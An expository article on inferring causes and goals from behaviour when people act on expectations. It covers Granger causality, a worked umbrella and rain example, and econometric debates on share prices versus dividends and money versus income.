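# Inferring Human Goals from Behaviour When People Act Before the Events They Expect

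## How causes are read from the order of events, and where foresight interferes

Inferring goals from behaviour means working out what a person was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Economists do this when they use purchases to estimate what households or firms want, and computer scientists do it when they write programs that guess a user's plan from the first few steps. The actor is the person whose behaviour is recorded, and the observer is whoever tries to explain it. The observer works from a behaviour trace, a dated record of what the actor did that may or may not include what the actor knew at the time.

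Observers infer causes largely from the order of events. If a shop cuts its prices on Monday and sells more on Tuesday, the price cut may have caused the extra sales, but not the reverse. Yet people also act on what they expect. A shopkeeper who foresees a rush on Tuesday hires help on Monday, so the hiring comes before the rush that is the reason for it. An observer who looks for reasons only among earlier events will miss the rush or conclude that the hiring brought the customers in.

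### Order in time as evidence of cause

A correlation between umbrella sales and rain does not show which causes the other, because the coefficient is the same in both directions. An experimenter can find the direction by changing one variable and observing the other. Economists and historians mostly cannot do that, and the easiest substitute they have is the order of events.

The order of events rules out any candidate cause that came after the effect, but most of the candidates that remain are unrelated to it. A barometer, for example, falls before a storm but does not cause it. An observer therefore needs a further condition to infer causation. The most widely used one comes from the econometrician Clive Granger (1934–2009): a cause must come before its effect and also carry information about the effect that a wide group of other variables does not. Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the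 Granger-causality fallacy*, traces this condition to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

### Granger causality

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, took up a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and defined cause in terms of forecasts. X Granger-causes Y if adding the past of X to the rest of the recorded past improves the forecast of Y.

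The definition compares two forecasts of the same quantity from two information sets. An information set is everything that a given party, actor or observer, knows at a given date. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should choose the conditional mean, that is, the average outcome over all the cases that share the same known facts; Sørensen (2005), in *Granger Causality*, states the result at the start of a set of lecture notes. Write Y(t+1) for the next value of Y, and let Z stand for the other recorded series. Then X Granger-causes Y when

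Var[ Y(t+1) | past of Y, Z and X ] < Var[ Y(t+1) | past of Y and Z ]

Each side of the inequality is the average squared error of the best forecast from that side's information. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, require the inequality to hold with X and Y alone and to still hold when any other recorded series are added. In the usual linear version, the analyst regresses Y on its own last few values, adds the last few values of X, and uses an F-test to check whether the added terms improve the fit more than chance would.

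Linear forecasts suit quantities but do badly with yes-or-no data, such as whether a day is wet or dry. *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality* (Chamberlain, 1982) therefore uses conditional independence instead. Under this definition, X does not cause Y if, given the past of Y, the past of X does not change the probabilities for the next value of Y.

The definition needs an assumption about time and another about information. On time, Granger wrote that the theory would "rely entirely on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past". In 1980 he made this the first of three axioms, which Maziarz lists. (The remaining two keep redundant series out of the information set and require causal relations to keep the same direction over time.)

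Granger's definition originally compared predictions of Y made using all the information in the universe with predictions made using all of it except X. He called this use of all information "completely unreal" and replaced it with a finite set of relevant recorded series. Any finding about whether X causes Y therefore holds only relative to that set. If the set leaves out a third series that drives both X and Y, the analyst may find what Granger called spurious causality.

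Hendry (2017) draws a stricter conclusion in *Granger Causality*, because nobody has the universe of information or could know that it was complete. If dropping X from a small model worsens the fit, the analyst has learned only that X is useful within that model. X may pass the test because it moves closely with a missing series that is the real cause of Y. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) point out in the memoir *Clive Granger* that adding variables can reverse the result. They add that Granger meant the test to use real forecasts of data not used to fit the model, and was disappointed that most users ran it within the sample.

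Granger causality is therefore about prediction, and does not show what would happen if someone intervened to set X instead of observing it.

### Acting on news

Foresight can seem to violate the axiom that causes precede their effects. Maziarz gives the example of companies that foresee inflation and stock up before prices rise. The purchases come first, but the companies make them because they expect the price rise. Maziarz treats this as a contradiction of the axiom and reports that researchers disagree on whether anticipated future values can cause present ones.

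The puzzle disappears once we distinguish the future event from the present belief about it. A company that buys in March because its managers expect higher prices in June is responding to what they have read and heard by March, not to the June prices. It will have made those purchases even if prices then stay flat. Hendry notes in a footnote that expectations rest on past information, so any effect they have on the present is an effect of the past.

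The managers respond to news, meaning the arrival of information about a later event. The date of news is when the actor learns it, however much later the event comes. Anticipation is a change in behaviour that news causes before the event.

A graph of these causes has five points: a signal, an expectation, a goal, an act and an event. An arrow runs from the signal to the expectation, because learning the signal changes what the actor believes. Arrows run to the act from both the expectation and the goal, because a person buys an umbrella only if they expect rain and want to stay dry. The event comes later. The signal predicts it, sometimes because an earlier condition produces both, as low air pressure leads to both a forecast of rain and the rain itself, and sometimes because the signal is news of a decision already made, such as a vote in June for a tax that starts in January. No arrow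 runs from the event back to anything earlier. In the simplest cases no arrow runs from the act to the event either, but shoppers who expect a shortage can cause one by emptying the shelves.

Every arrow in this graph runs forward in time, so the axiom about time still holds. The condition about information fails because the observer lacks the signal that the actor has. The observer does see the act, which depends on that signal, so the act helps the observer predict the event without causing it, much as a barometer reading helps predict the weather.

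How well people's behaviour predicts later events depends on the quality of their expectations. Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts equal the true conditional averages given what they know, or, as Maziarz puts it more plainly, that nobody could predict better without better information. The assumption allows large errors but not systematic ones. Granger's test can go wrong even without rational expectations, as long as people's behaviour anticipates events correctly more often than it would by chance.

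### Umbrellas that cause rain

Take a town where rain falls on 30% of days, each day independently of the others. Every morning the weather service says whether it expects rain on the following day. It announces rain before 80% of wet days and before 20% of dry ones. People buy umbrellas on the days when it announces rain and on no others. An observer has a daily record of umbrella sales and rain, and has never heard of the weather service. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are these:

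| | Rain next day | Dry next day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain announced, umbrellas sold | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| No rain announced, no umbrellas sold | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The best forecast of rain tomorrow from past rain alone is always 0.30, because the days are independent. With sales in the data, the forecast becomes 240/380, or 0.63, after a day with sales, and 60/620, or about 0.10, after a day without. The average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.14, so umbrella sales Granger-cause rain. Past rain does not Granger-cause sales, because it has no bearing on the next announcement and so does not help to forecast them. The observer therefore gets a one-way result, from umbrellas to rain, which more data of the same kind would only strengthen.

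Each announcement is news to the buyers, dated to the morning they hear it. An announcement of rain raises the chance of rain from 0.30 to 0.63, and a morning without one lowers it to 0.10. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.30. A buyer with rational expectations believes 0.63 after hearing an announcement of rain. A buyer who takes the announcement as certain makes a systematic error but still buys on the same days, so the observer's result is the same.

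If the town council bans umbrella sales, rain will still fall on 30% of days. Butler and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(X = x), for a variable that someone sets from outside. The chance of rain after a day when nobody happens to buy an umbrella is 0.10, but after do(no sales), when the council stops everybody from buying one, it is 0.30. An observer who wrongly concluded from the Granger result that umbrella sales cause rain would expect the ban to prevent two-thirds of wet days.

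Adding the announcements to the data also exposes the mistake. The example needs some noise to show this, because sales and announcements otherwise coincide exactly and each makes the other redundant. If umbrellas sell on 90% of the days with an announcement of rain and on 10% of the days without, then judging by sales alone, the chance of rain is 0.55 when umbrellas sell and 0.13 when they don't. Once the announcements are included, the chance is 0.63 after an announcement of rain and 0.10 without one, whether or not umbrellas sell. Granger discussed a similar case, in which two series are noisy readings of a hidden one. Each, taken alone, appears to cause a later series, and his remedy was to add the hidden series to the data.

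### Christmas cards

The stock example of mistaking order for cause is that Christmas cards cause Christmas, since card sales rise every year before Christmas arrives. The example, which gave Atukeren's *Christmas cards, Easter bunnies, and Granger-causality* (2008) its title, is a fair warning against reading cause from order alone, but it fails as an objection to Granger's test. The test measures whether card sales improve on a forecast from the past of Christmas itself, and that forecast is already perfect. In a monthly record with a 1 for every December and a 0 for every other month, the value from twelve months ago predicts the present value exactly, so the error variance is zero and card sales cannot lower it.

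Granger concluded that, in general, if a series can be predicted exactly from its own past, nothing except that past causes it in his sense. He granted that this may conflict with common sense in some cases, but said it was hard to find a testable definition that would cover them.

A careless test can still conclude that Christmas card sales cause Christmas. Suppose an analyst uses daily data and a model that looks back only four weeks. The window excludes last Christmas, and nothing else in the model separates March from December, so a surge in card sales becomes the best clue that Christmas is near. Butler and colleagues warn that too short a window can hide slow causes. In this example it creates a false cause, which disappears when the analyst adds the date to the data.

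People who buy cards and people who buy umbrellas both look ahead, but the card buyers rely on a calendar that the observer also has, while the umbrella buyers rely on a forecast that the observer lacks. Granger's test misleads when the actor has information that helps predict the event and is missing from the recorded past. If the weather service announced rain at random on 38% of days, people would buy just as many umbrellas, but the chance of rain after a sale would stay at 0.30.

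Expectations make Granger tests contradict the real direction of causation only when actors know more than the observer's data contain, so Maziarz goes too far in writing that the tests will do this if people have rational expectations. In the conclusions, Maziarz is more careful and treats reversal through expectations as one possible explanation of a one-way result, along with a true effect, a common cause and data sampled too infrequently.

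### Wrong direction, wrong date, wrong goal

Foresight can mislead an observer in three ways, and the umbrella record is enough to show all of them.

An observer gets the direction of causation wrong by mistaking an act for the cause of the event the actor was preparing for. The test on umbrellas and rain leads to this error. It would be the same mistake to believe that a rise in share prices causes the dividends that follow it. Economists have long disputed whether money drives income because the same mistake could be made there.

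An observer makes the error of date by placing the cause at the event instead of at the news of it. Suppose the observer suspects that rain affects umbrella sales and compares wet days with dry days. Umbrellas sell on 38% of wet days and 38% of dry days, because sales follow tomorrow's forecast rather than today's weather. The observer would wrongly conclude that people ignore rain when they buy umbrellas. When only part of the response comes before the event, a comparison around the event's date captures only the later part and understates the total response.

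Coarse records make the dating harder still. Granger noted that a cause with a lag of one period looks simultaneous with its effect if readings are taken only every second period. In weekly totals, the announcement, the purchase and the rain would usually fall in the same week, so their order would be lost.

The third error is to mistake what the actor wanted. Seven in ten days with umbrella sales are dry, so an observer who explains purchases by the weather at the time may decide that the buyers wanted shade. An observer who infers the goal from what happened next would also make mistakes. Of the 380 days with sales, 140 come before a dry day, and on those days this observer would conclude that the buyers wanted something other than to keep dry. In fact, the buyers wanted to keep dry every time. To infer this, the observer has to know what they expected, because an act depends on both an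 expectation and a goal, and different combinations of the two can lead to the same purchase.

### What current methods assume about hidden causes

Researchers who look for causes in time series now usually state the condition about information as an explicit assumption called causal sufficiency. Butler and colleagues define it as the absence of any unobserved process that causes two of the variables in the system. Seven of the nine representative methods they compare assume causal sufficiency, including Granger's linear test and a neural-network version of that test.

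In their tutorial, Butler and colleagues also distinguish several meanings that an arrow from X to Y can have in this literature. It can mean that X helps to predict Y, that the behaviour of the two is synchronised, or that setting X from outside would change the distribution of Y. Umbrella sales help to predict rain, for example, but changing them from outside would not change the chance of rain. Butler and colleagues add that different mechanisms can generate the same probability distribution, so an analyst needs some assumption beyond the statistical information to infer the effect of an intervention from a predictive relationship.

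Bodik and Pasche (2024), in *Granger Causality in Extremes*, allow the word "cause" only when the recorded series are sufficient, meaning that no further information available at the time would change the conclusion. Where this is not credible, a positive result makes X only a potential or "prima facie" cause. The umbrella record fails the condition because adding the announcements changes the conclusion. Researchers cannot run that check on a series that was never recorded. Bodik and Pasche also prove that, given a large sample and certain assumptions about the tails of the distributions, hidden common causes do not alter the results of their own method, which infers links from extreme values. That proof does not cover a yes-or-no record of purchases, which has no such tails.

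Two of the nine methods relax causal sufficiency. LPCMCI removes links by repeatedly testing for conditional independence, and it can draw a two-headed arrow between series to mark a hidden common cause. It can show that a hidden cause exists and roughly when it acts, but not what it is, and it takes much more computation than methods that assume sufficiency. Convergent cross mapping comes from the theory of deterministic systems and does not formally need the assumption, though Butler and colleagues note that a strong unobserved driver can still produce false links. From umbrella sales and rain alone, a method like LPCMCI could establish at most that something unrecorded lies behind both. It would take other evidence to show that this was a forecast, which people heard and acted on.

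In *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) use interventions to distinguish true causal links from false ones. Their example is retail sales in several regions. Unrecorded consumer sentiment affects sales of two kinds of product, so that one seems to drive the other, and this false link can be as steady across regions as a true one. A promotion that changes a true link in some regions distinguishes it from the false link, which need not change there. Their method, GRACE, searches for such changes without labels showing which regions had a promotion. They show that, under a linear model, GRACE can identify the right regions if the promotion changes the link in at least one region but fewer than half, and if the change is large enough.

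The proof assumes that the hidden factor contributes equally everywhere. That may not hold when people act on foresight, because what they know differs from place to place. If one town gets a better weather service, which announces rain before 95% of wet days and only 5% of dry ones, the chance of rain after a day of umbrella sales rises there from 0.63 to 0.89. The link between umbrellas and rain would then shift in that town much as a true causal link shifts under a promotion, even though umbrellas have no effect on rain.

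## Share prices that move before dividends

Share buyers respond to forecasts of dividends, the cash that companies pay to shareholders, much as umbrella buyers respond to forecasts of rain. Share prices therefore move when investors learn about a coming dividend, before the company pays it.

### The present value model

In the standard model, a share is worth the sum of all the dividends investors expect from it, each discounted for the wait. If investors require a return of r per year, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/(1+r) today. That fraction is the discount factor, the weight they put on next year relative to this one. Write P(t) for the price just after the company pays its dividend D(t), and E for what investors expect given what they know at that date. Then

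P(t) = E[D(t+1)]/(1+r) + E[D(t+2)]/(1+r)² + E[D(t+3)]/(1+r)³ + …

The simplest version of the model assumes rational expectations and a constant required return. If investors expect a dividend of $5 a year for ever and require a 5% return, the price is $5/0.05, or $100.

James Hamilton uses this model in the textbook *Time Series Analysis* (1994) to show how Granger's test can reverse cause and effect. Dividends in the example follow the rule

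D(t) = d + u(t) + δu(t−1) + v(t)

Here d is the average dividend, and u and v are independent noise terms with an average of zero. A surprise of type u affects this year's dividend and, scaled by δ, next year's. A large order might do this if the customer pays in two parts. A surprise of type v affects only one year's dividend. Investors observe u(t) in year t.

In year t, investors know u(t) but nothing about later surprises. They expect a dividend of d + δu(t) next year and d in every year after that. Putting these expectations into the present value formula gives

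P(t) = d/r + δu(t)/(1+r)

The price therefore reveals u(t). Solving last year's price for δu(t−1) and substituting the result into the rule for dividends gives

D(t) = −d/r + (1+r)P(t−1) + u(t) + v(t)

Last year's price captures everything that anyone could have known last year about this year's dividend. Past dividends, however, do not help to forecast the price, because the price depends only on u(t), which is independent of everything before year t. Granger's test therefore gives a one-way result from price to dividend, even though the expected dividend sets the price.

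Suppose d is $5, r is 5% and δ is 0.8, and that u and v are normally distributed with standard deviations of $1 and $0.60. The average price is $100. In a year when u is $1, investors expect a dividend of $5.80 next year, and the price is $100.76. An observer who always forecasts the average dividend has an average squared error of 2.00. The best forecast from past dividends lowers the error to 1.60, and adding last year's price lowers it to 1.36. The price helps because an observer who sees only dividends cannot tell whether a high one came from u, which carries over to the next year's dividend, or from v, which does not. If v were always zero, a long record of dividends would reveal u, and the price would add nothing.

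Intervening on the price shows the mistake here too. Suppose a buyer pushes the price up to $110 for reasons unrelated to the company. The observer's equation then forecasts a dividend of $15.50, but the company still pays about $5. If the directors instead announce that the average dividend will be $4 from next year on, the price immediately falls to about $80.

### Campbell and Shiller's test

Campbell and Shiller (1987), in *Cointegration and Tests of Present Value Models*, turned this reasoning into a test on real data. Actual prices and dividends both drift over time, which makes ordinary regressions on their levels unreliable. Campbell and Shiller therefore worked with the spread, the gap between the price and a fixed multiple of the latest dividend. Under the present value model the multiple is 1/r, and the spread equals

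P(t) − D(t)/r = [(1+r)/r] × the sum over future years i of E[D(t+i) − D(t+i−1)]/(1+r)^i

If investors expect dividends to stay constant, the spread is zero, and if they expect growth, it is positive. The spread is therefore their forecast of future changes in dividends.

If investors know nothing useful beyond past dividends, the spread must be an exact linear function of those dividends, but in practice it never is. If they know more than the observer, the spread reflects some of that extra knowledge and must Granger-cause changes in dividends. The observer does not need to find out what investors know, because the price already reflects it.

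Campbell and Shiller applied the test to inflation-adjusted annual data for the Standard and Poor's index of US shares from 1871 to 1986. They used a vector autoregression (VAR), which regresses each of several series on the past values of all of them. They tried two values for the required return, the average return on shares and an estimate from the relation between prices and dividends.

| Result in Campbell and Shiller's data | Required return 8.2% | Required return 3.2% |
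|---|---|---|
| Significance level at which the spread Granger-causes dividend changes | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Significance level at which dividend changes Granger-cause the spread | 63.3% | 1.8% |
| Variance of the actual spread divided by variance of the VAR's forecast (standard error) | 67.2 (86.0) | 4.8 (5.4) |
| Correlation between the actual spread and the VAR's forecast (standard error) | −0.46 (0.80) | 0.91 (0.21) |

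The first row matches Hamilton's example in that the spread clearly helps to forecast dividends. At 8.2%, the forecasting works in that direction only. The lower rows test the stronger claim that the spread equals the best available forecast of dividend changes, and the evidence for this is much weaker. The spread hardly resembles that forecast at 8.2%. It moves closely with the forecast at 3.2%, but Campbell and Shiller warn that this correlation may be partly spurious.

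The result also depends on which year's dividend is used to calculate the spread. The prices are for January, while companies pay the dividends over the year that follows. Campbell and Shiller assumed that investors in January know only the previous year's dividend, so they used that one. They note that Robert Engle and Mark Watson used the dividend for the year just beginning and found no Granger causality from the spread to dividends. Investors may therefore foresee the coming year's dividends much better than later ones.

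Bonds gave a closer fit than shares. The yield on a long-term bond should reflect the short-term interest rates that investors expect over its life, so the gap between long and short rates should forecast changes in short rates. The gap did so in monthly US data from 1959 to 1978, and its correlation with the VAR's forecast was 0.98. Anticipation may not fully explain this result, because the regressions would look the same if the gap also had some causal effect on short rates. Campbell and Shiller (1988) point out in *Interpreting Cointegrated Models* that it might, by influencing the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

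Shirvani and Wilbratte, in *Valuation Ratios As Stock Market Predictors*, ran Granger tests on quarterly US data from 1901 to 1999. They found that the ratio of prices to earnings (company profits) predicted growth in earnings over five years, and that the dividend yield (dividends divided by price) predicted growth in dividends. Both results were significant at the 1% level on their main test. Neither ratio predicted growth in share prices, even at the 10% level. They conclude that prices reflect sound forecasts of company performance, provided that the return investors require is constant. Their equations explain 93% to 98% of the variation, but that figure is inflated because successive five-year averages share nineteen of their twenty quarters.

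### Whether prices move too much

Shiller (1981) argued in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes* that prices move for reasons other than dividends most of the time. This could be true even if prices help to forecast dividends. Let P* be the price investors would pay if they knew all future dividends exactly. Under the present value model, the actual price P is the best forecast of P*. The error of a best forecast is uncorrelated with the forecast, since otherwise investors could use the correlation to improve the forecast. The variance of P* is therefore the variance of P plus the variance of the error, so P cannot vary more than P*.

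Hamilton's example satisfies this limit easily. With the numbers above, the standard deviation is $0.76 for the price and $5.86 for P*. In Shiller's data, the price varies more than P*. For the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979, measured relative to its long-run growth, the standard deviation was 50.1 for the price and 9.0 for P*. For a fixed set of thirty large companies from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Even the Great Depression had little effect on P*, because dividends were far below trend in only a few years and P* averages over decades.

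Some critics objected that Shiller's calculation assumes dividends vary around a stable trend, which understates how uncertain future dividends were. West's *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility* derived a limit on price surprises that doesn't need this assumption, and the US data decisively violated that limit too. Shiller also considered the defence that investors reasonably feared disasters that never came. He replied that the disasters would have had to be many times worse than the Depression, and that nobody can test an explanation based on events that did not happen.

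*Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends* (Campbell and Shiller, 1988) found more direct evidence by adding a thirty-year average of company earnings to the VAR. If the price were the best forecast of discounted dividends, no other public data could improve on it. But the best forecast put about three-quarters of the weight on past earnings and one-quarter on the current price. Actual yearly returns had a correlation of 0.92 with the returns the model implied but varied about four times as much, so prices tended to move in the right direction but too far.

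The ratio of the earnings average to the current price also helped to forecast returns. It explained 57% of the variation in inflation-adjusted returns over the next ten years, but only 7% over the next year. Campbell and Shiller argue that this predictability and the excess volatility are the same phenomenon. When the price is above the value that later dividends justify, people who buy at that price earn poor long-run returns.

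### Required returns that vary

The main reply to Shiller drops the assumption of a constant required return. If investors accept lower returns in good times, prices rise even when nobody expects higher dividends. Shiller had anticipated this reply and pointed out that nobody observes the required return directly, and that some path of required returns will make the formula fit any record of prices and dividends exactly. He therefore calculated how much the required return would have had to vary to fit the Standard and Poor's data. The range was about −4% to 13.5%, which he thought implausible.

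Cochrane (2011), in *Presidential Address*, argued that required returns do vary this much. When prices are high relative to dividends, dividends must later grow quickly, returns must later be low, or the ratio must stay high. In US data from 1947 to 2009, Cochrane found that high ratios were followed by low returns over the next fifteen years, and that these returns accounted for all of the variation in the ratio. Dividend growth accounted for essentially none. Cochrane reported no standard errors for these long-run estimates, but stressed that they are close to the opposite of what economists expected in the 1970s.

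Differences between the samples could explain why this seems to contradict the finding that prices forecast dividends. In Campbell and Shiller's data, which begin in 1871, a high price relative to dividends was followed by faster dividend growth the next year. This relation is missing from Cochrane's postwar data. Dividends varied more before 1946, so investors had more to foresee. A Granger test on postwar data alone could easily miss investors' foresight, because changes in required returns would hide it.

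The answer also depends on which quantity the analyst wants to explain. In *The sources of stock market fluctuations*, Cochrane (2015) attributes all variation in the price-dividend ratio to expected returns. He attributes variation in one-year returns half to expected returns and half to news about dividends, and all long-run variation in prices to news about dividends.

The dispute is still open. Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated Shiller's analysis on data from 1963 to 2018 and found that excess volatility was smaller but still strong. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2024), in *There is No Excess Volatility Puzzle*, reproduced US share prices from 1929 to 2023 using a model with a constant discount rate. In the model, investors receive news about how large dividends will be in the long run relative to consumer spending. If the discount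 rate is low, dividends in the distant future count for a lot, so small pieces of news about them move prices a great deal.

Atkeson and colleagues choose each year's long-run expectation to fit that year's price, so the exact match is not evidence in itself. This is Shiller's difficulty again, with expectations in place of required returns. A better check is whether earlier data predict the news the model infers, and they find that the data do not appear to. The result also depends heavily on the normal ratio of prices to dividends. In one version of the model, there is no puzzle if the ratio is 45 or more, as in recent years, but there is if it is 20 or 25, as in the early decades. Atkeson and colleagues answered Shiller's question with "No" in their original abstract and "not necessarily" in a revised one.

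### What a purchase reveals about the buyer

Suppose a share that used to sell for $100 now sells for $125. Investors who require a 5% return may have raised the yearly dividend they expect from $5 to $6.25. Or they may still expect $5 and now accept a 4% return. The new price is the same whether investors changed their beliefs about the dividend or the return they want.

A single trader who expects $5 a year in dividends and requires a 5% return will pay up to $100 for a share, and so will one who expects $7 and requires 7%. The most a trader will pay therefore doesn't reveal the forecast or the required return on its own. An observer who also learns the forecast can work out the required return and subtract what safe bonds pay, but the remainder depends both on how risky the trader thinks the share is and on how much the trader minds risk.

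Low returns after a period of high prices may mean that investors knowingly accepted them, or that they expected better and were disappointed. Cochrane's calculation favours the first reading only if expectations were rational. A record of investors' forecasts at the time would help to distinguish the two. Changes in what investors believe and want can also have opposite effects on prices and cancel out. Cochrane notes that at the bottom of a recession investors are likely to expect fast growth and also to require high returns, so the ratio of prices to dividends may barely move.

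Observers can misread the aims of company managers from data on share prices and dividends. The economists Terry Marsh and Robert Merton found that dividends tend to move towards a level in line with share prices, and concluded that managers adjust dividends gradually towards a target. Campbell and Shiller obtained very similar estimates from artificial data in which dividends moved at random and prices were forecasts of them with some noise added. Since the pattern appeared there without any target, finding it in real data does not show that managers have one.

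## Money that rises before income

In the United States, money growth tends to slow before business activity declines and to pick up before it recovers. If this is because changes in money cause changes in income, a central bank could prevent many recessions by keeping money growth steady. But people change how much money they hold, and central banks change how much they supply, partly because of the business conditions they expect. Money could therefore change before income without causing income to change, much as share prices change before dividends do.

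### The timing evidence

Friedman and Schwartz (1965), in *Money and Business Cycles*, documented the pattern with US data from 1867 to 1960. They defined money as the public's currency plus its deposits at commercial banks. The money stock rose during most recessions as well as most booms, so they used its growth rate. They compared the turning points in that rate with the National Bureau of Economic Research's dates for the peaks and troughs of business activity.

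| Turning point in money growth | Average lead at business peaks | Average lead at business troughs |
|---|---|---|
| Month of highest or lowest growth | 18 months | 12 months |
| Month when growth steps down or up to a new level | 7 months | 4 months |

The averages cover 21 peaks and 21 troughs, and the leads vary a good deal, with standard deviations of six to eight months. Friedman and Schwartz used the steps because monthly growth rates are so jagged that several months often seem equally plausible turning points. Friedman, Conard and colleagues (1964), in *Reports on Selected Bureau Programs*, add that the step dates roughly mark when the money stock itself is highest or lowest relative to its trend.

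The 18-month lead is less impressive than it sounds because it compares the growth rate of money with the level of income. Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, points out that the rate of change of a smooth wave turns before the wave does, by a year in a four-year cycle. Even if money rose and fell exactly in step with income, money growth would therefore peak 12 months before income.

### Tobin's two models

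Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1970 that money might rise before income because banks supply money on demand. When people plan to spend more, they need more money at once, but output takes longer to respond as each round of spending leads to the next. *Money and Income* (Tobin, 1969) makes the same general point with a full model. It compares an "ultra-Keynesian" economy, in which money has no effect on income, with an economy built on Friedman's ideas.

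In the ultra-Keynesian model, the central bank supplies whatever money people want to hold, both for payments, which grow with income, and as part of their financial wealth. As Cagan describes the mechanism, an expansion raises incomes and therefore tax revenue, so the government runs a smaller deficit and issues fewer new bonds. Firms issue more bonds to pay for investment, but Tobin assumes that this only partly makes up for the fall in government borrowing. Financial wealth therefore grows more slowly, and the demand for money as part of that wealth weakens. Tobin also assumes that this outweighs the growing need for money for payments, so the money stock starts to fall while income is still rising.

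A simple example shows how this could produce the leads in the data. Suppose income follows a smooth four-year cycle and wealth grows fastest, relative to its trend, when income is lowest. Wealth then peaks as income rises past its average, 12 months before income peaks. If the parts of money demand that depend on wealth and income swing by equal amounts, money peaks halfway between the two, 6 months before income. Money growth peaks 12 months before money does, so it leads income by 18 months. Friedman and Schwartz found leads of 7 and 18 months at business peaks. The match is worse at troughs, because a smooth cycle has the same leads at troughs as at peaks, while the observed leads differ.

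In the Friedman-style model, money drives income. People decide how much money to hold based on their permanent income, the long-run income they expect. They estimate it by averaging their income over recent years, and Friedman and Schwartz give the current year a weight of about a third. If the central bank increases the money stock, permanent income has to rise until people are willing to hold the extra money. Because current income has such a small weight in the estimate, it has to rise by much more than permanent income does. Friedman and Schwartz calculated that a 1% increase in money would raise income by 1.84%. They took this as support for the theory, because income in their data varies about twice as much as money does.

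But the same reasoning makes the lead too short. Current income has to jump as soon as money rises, while permanent income catches up slowly. On the four-year wave, with Friedman and Schwartz's weights, permanent income and money both peak about 10 months after current income. Money growth therefore leads current income by only about 2 months.

Tobin concluded that money looks more like a cause of income in the ultra-Keynesian model, where it has no effect, than in the Friedman-style model, where it does cause income. The timing in the ultra-Keynesian model matched Friedman and Schwartz's summary, while the timing in the Friedman-style model differed considerably from it.

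Cagan doubts that Tobin's mechanism explains the historical record, because it requires a large government deficit and the US deficit was small for most of the country's history. The Friedman-style model would also produce a longer lead if people took time to adjust their money holdings. Tobin's comparison therefore leaves open whether money drives income, but it shows that a long lead is not evidence for this.

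### What Friedman rested his case on

Friedman replied that he did not infer causation from timing. Tobin answered that, if so, the many pages on timing were "descriptive but irrelevant detail". According to *Milton Friedman's Stance* (Hoover, 2004), Friedman also denied claiming that money was the principal cause of changes in income, and acknowledged that income influences money too.

The earlier writings largely support this reply. Friedman and Schwartz had already imagined that the production of dressmakers' pins might turn before business does, as regularly as money does. Even then, nobody would conclude that pins cause recessions, because pins are a trifling part of the economy and nobody can think how they could have such large effects. In his 1964 report, Friedman did count timing as evidence on the direction of influence, but he listed it third, after the historical circumstances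 of changes in money and the behaviour of the separate quantities that determine the money stock.

Friedman and Schwartz thought the historical circumstances were the most convincing evidence. They looked for changes in money that business conditions at the time could not explain. From 1896 to 1913, for example, US money and incomes both grew as new mines and better refining increased the world's supply of gold. The domestic boom on its own would have sent gold abroad and reduced the money stock. In 1920 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sharply raised its lending rate to banks, and in 1936 and 1937 it doubled banks' required reserves. The money stock fell after both decisions, and severe recessions accompanied the falls.

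Cagan adds the case of the 1914 banking panic, when a law passed six years earlier allowed banks to issue emergency notes. The money stock did not fall much, and no severe recession followed.

These cases could still be hard to interpret if the Federal Reserve was acting on forecasts. Cagan replies that policy rarely rests on forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead, and that central banks try to offset the changes in spending they foresee as often as they reinforce them. Acting on forecasts would therefore not ordinarily lead to a pattern of high money growth followed by high income. This answer does not cover commercial banks, which may cut lending when they expect bad times, or households, which may cut their deposits for the same reason.

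The historical evidence is also much weaker for mild recessions. Friedman and Schwartz wrote that, based on minor cycles alone, they could not put the chance that business activity was mainly driving money much below 50%. They put it lower because they thought mild and severe recessions probably had the same explanation.

### Sims's tests

In 1972 Christopher Sims applied Granger's definition to the dispute, using quarterly figures for US money and income since the Second World War. Sims's test adds future money to a regression of income on past money. If income affects money, this quarter's income is related to next quarter's money, so future money will help to explain present income. If money doesn't respond to income, future money should not help. Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, illustrate the second case with a Federal Reserve that sets the money stock by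 spinning a roulette wheel. The spins don't depend on income, so next quarter's spin can't help to explain income now.

Sims found that causality in Granger's sense ran one way, from money to income. This seemed to support Friedman, but the umbrella sales in the earlier example give the same one-way result without causing rain.

The result was also fragile. Money and income both change slowly, so if income affects money within the same quarter, it will also be correlated with money in earlier quarters. Economists filter the data to remove this persistence before they run the test. Studies that used other filters and data from other countries had mixed results. Cagan quotes Edgar Feige and Douglas Pearce's conclusion that an "essentially arbitrary choice" of filter can significantly affect the results.

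Sims returned to the question in 1980 using a vector autoregression (VAR), which made separate filtering unnecessary and allowed more variables. In a system of money, prices and industrial production, money helped to forecast postwar output. When Sims added a short-term interest rate, money was no longer significant, and the interest rate accounted for most of the effect previously credited to money.

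Cagan repeated the exercise with quarterly data from 1951 to mid-1987. Money was highly significant when the regression left out the interest rate, and significant at the 3.5% level when it included the rate. Most output forecasts came within about 1% of the actual figure whether or not the regression included money. James Stock and Mark Watson found that money became significant again in Sims's monthly system when they started the data in 1960 and removed trends. None of these results is secure enough to settle the matter.

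Sims explains the interest rate result by foresight. If firms expect investment to become less profitable, they cut their orders for new equipment, so its price falls. Existing equipment still earns as much as before, so its yield, meaning its earnings relative to its price, goes up, and interest rates rise with it. Output falls later. The interest rate therefore predicts the fall in output without causing it. Cagan does not believe that investors can see so far ahead, and argues that short-term interest rates should fall if firms are borrowing less.

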